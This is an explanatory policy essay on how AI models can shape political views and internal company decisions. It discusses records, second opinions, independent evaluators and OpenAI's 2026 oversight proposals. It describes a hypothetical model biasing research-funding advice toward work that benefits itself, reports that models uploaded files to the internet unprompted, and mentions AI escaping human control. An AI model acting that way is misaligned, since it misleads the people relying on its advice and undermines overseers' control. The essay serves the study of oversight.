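AI companies already make different choices about what their models will argue for. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, while leading models from other companies usually agreed. Few people would object to that refusal, but companies could also control what their models argue about a disputed policy. That control would have the most effect in a chatbot that people use every day, because no campaign has to persuade them to start talking to it. The EU's rules on political advertising would not obviously cover such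 a chatbot, because its political answers are not normally adverts for anyone.

Voters might also gain if models gave them more information than campaigns do now. Hackenburg and colleagues say that models should be compared with existing political advocacy, much of which is selective or misleading. A model that is right 80% of the time might therefore improve on the leaflet it replaces. But people could also struggle to pick out what matters from so many claims. People rarely recognise the false ones, so the researchers conclude that accuracy will depend more on those who build and deploy the models than on the audience. Suppliers are well placed to improve accuracy, which is a reason to make them responsible for it and to check how they use that power.

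### Model-written advice inside AI companies

Laws and company policies focus much less on a developer's own staff. Under the EU's Code, harmful manipulation can involve high-stakes decision-makers as well as the public. The Code's definition of insider threats also includes hostile operations by AI models, alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies. But a model that rates some research proposals 3 points too high may have no hostile aim, and nobody may have noticed its bias.

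Records would make such a bias easier to find. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, signatories record the key decisions they make when assessing and reducing systemic risks, so that they can show them to the EU's AI Office. This covers safety decisions, but not research budgets or the retirement of models. A useful record of a budget or retirement decision would include the question put to the model, its advice, the decision and the name of the person who made it. An auditor could then check whether the advice consistently favoured work that benefits the model, and how often staff followed it.

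Keeping records takes little extra work, because companies already log much of what their models do. But records help only after the fact, and only if someone examines them. A company might also find it awkward to preserve evidence that its managers had followed bad advice.

A second opinion can reduce the bias before a decision if its source doesn't have the same bias. In the earlier funding example, a 3-point bias gave the favoured work about 12 places instead of 10. If the company averaged the model's scores with an unbiased reviewer's, the bias would fall to 1.5 points and the favoured work would get about 11 places, assuming the spread of scores stayed the same. Another copy of the same model would leave the bias at 3 points. A different company's model might do better, but it could share some of the bias if it had learned from similar text or also favoured more AI research. People who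 haven't seen the first model's scores are a safer choice for large decisions, though they are slower and have biases too.

Outside evaluators are in principle the strongest of these checks, because their careers don't depend on the decision. The Code defines an independent evaluator as someone who has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and who reaches conclusions free from its control. The evaluators Anthropic plans to embed would need contracts that protect this freedom, and they would need to see decisions about budgets and retirements as well as tests of dangerous capabilities.

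OpenAI made several related proposals between September and December 2026:

- In September it called for international standards on evidence and safeguards. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports its concern that people could lose practical control over AI development as AI does more of the research.
- On 16 September it published a procedure for disclosing cases in which its models behave in unintended ways. Researchers report them to senior safety staff, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.
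- OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, includes testing models' alignment and closely monitoring their behaviour when staff use them internally.
- Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports.

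The disclosure procedure works best for visible events. The cases OpenAI revealed included models uploading files to the internet without being told to, which leaves a trace. Slightly biased advice looks like ordinary work, so a researcher would have to compare many pieces of advice before having anything to report.

OpenAI wants to base the proposed limits on a set of tests, mainly perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. InfoCom reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity would probably also be a poor guide to persuasiveness, since more capable models are not reliably more persuasive.

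The first limit would concern whether people can still monitor the models, which is more relevant to advice. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. A manager who can't follow the reasons for a recommendation can only accept it on trust or reject it. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures because the figures come from the company's internal code.
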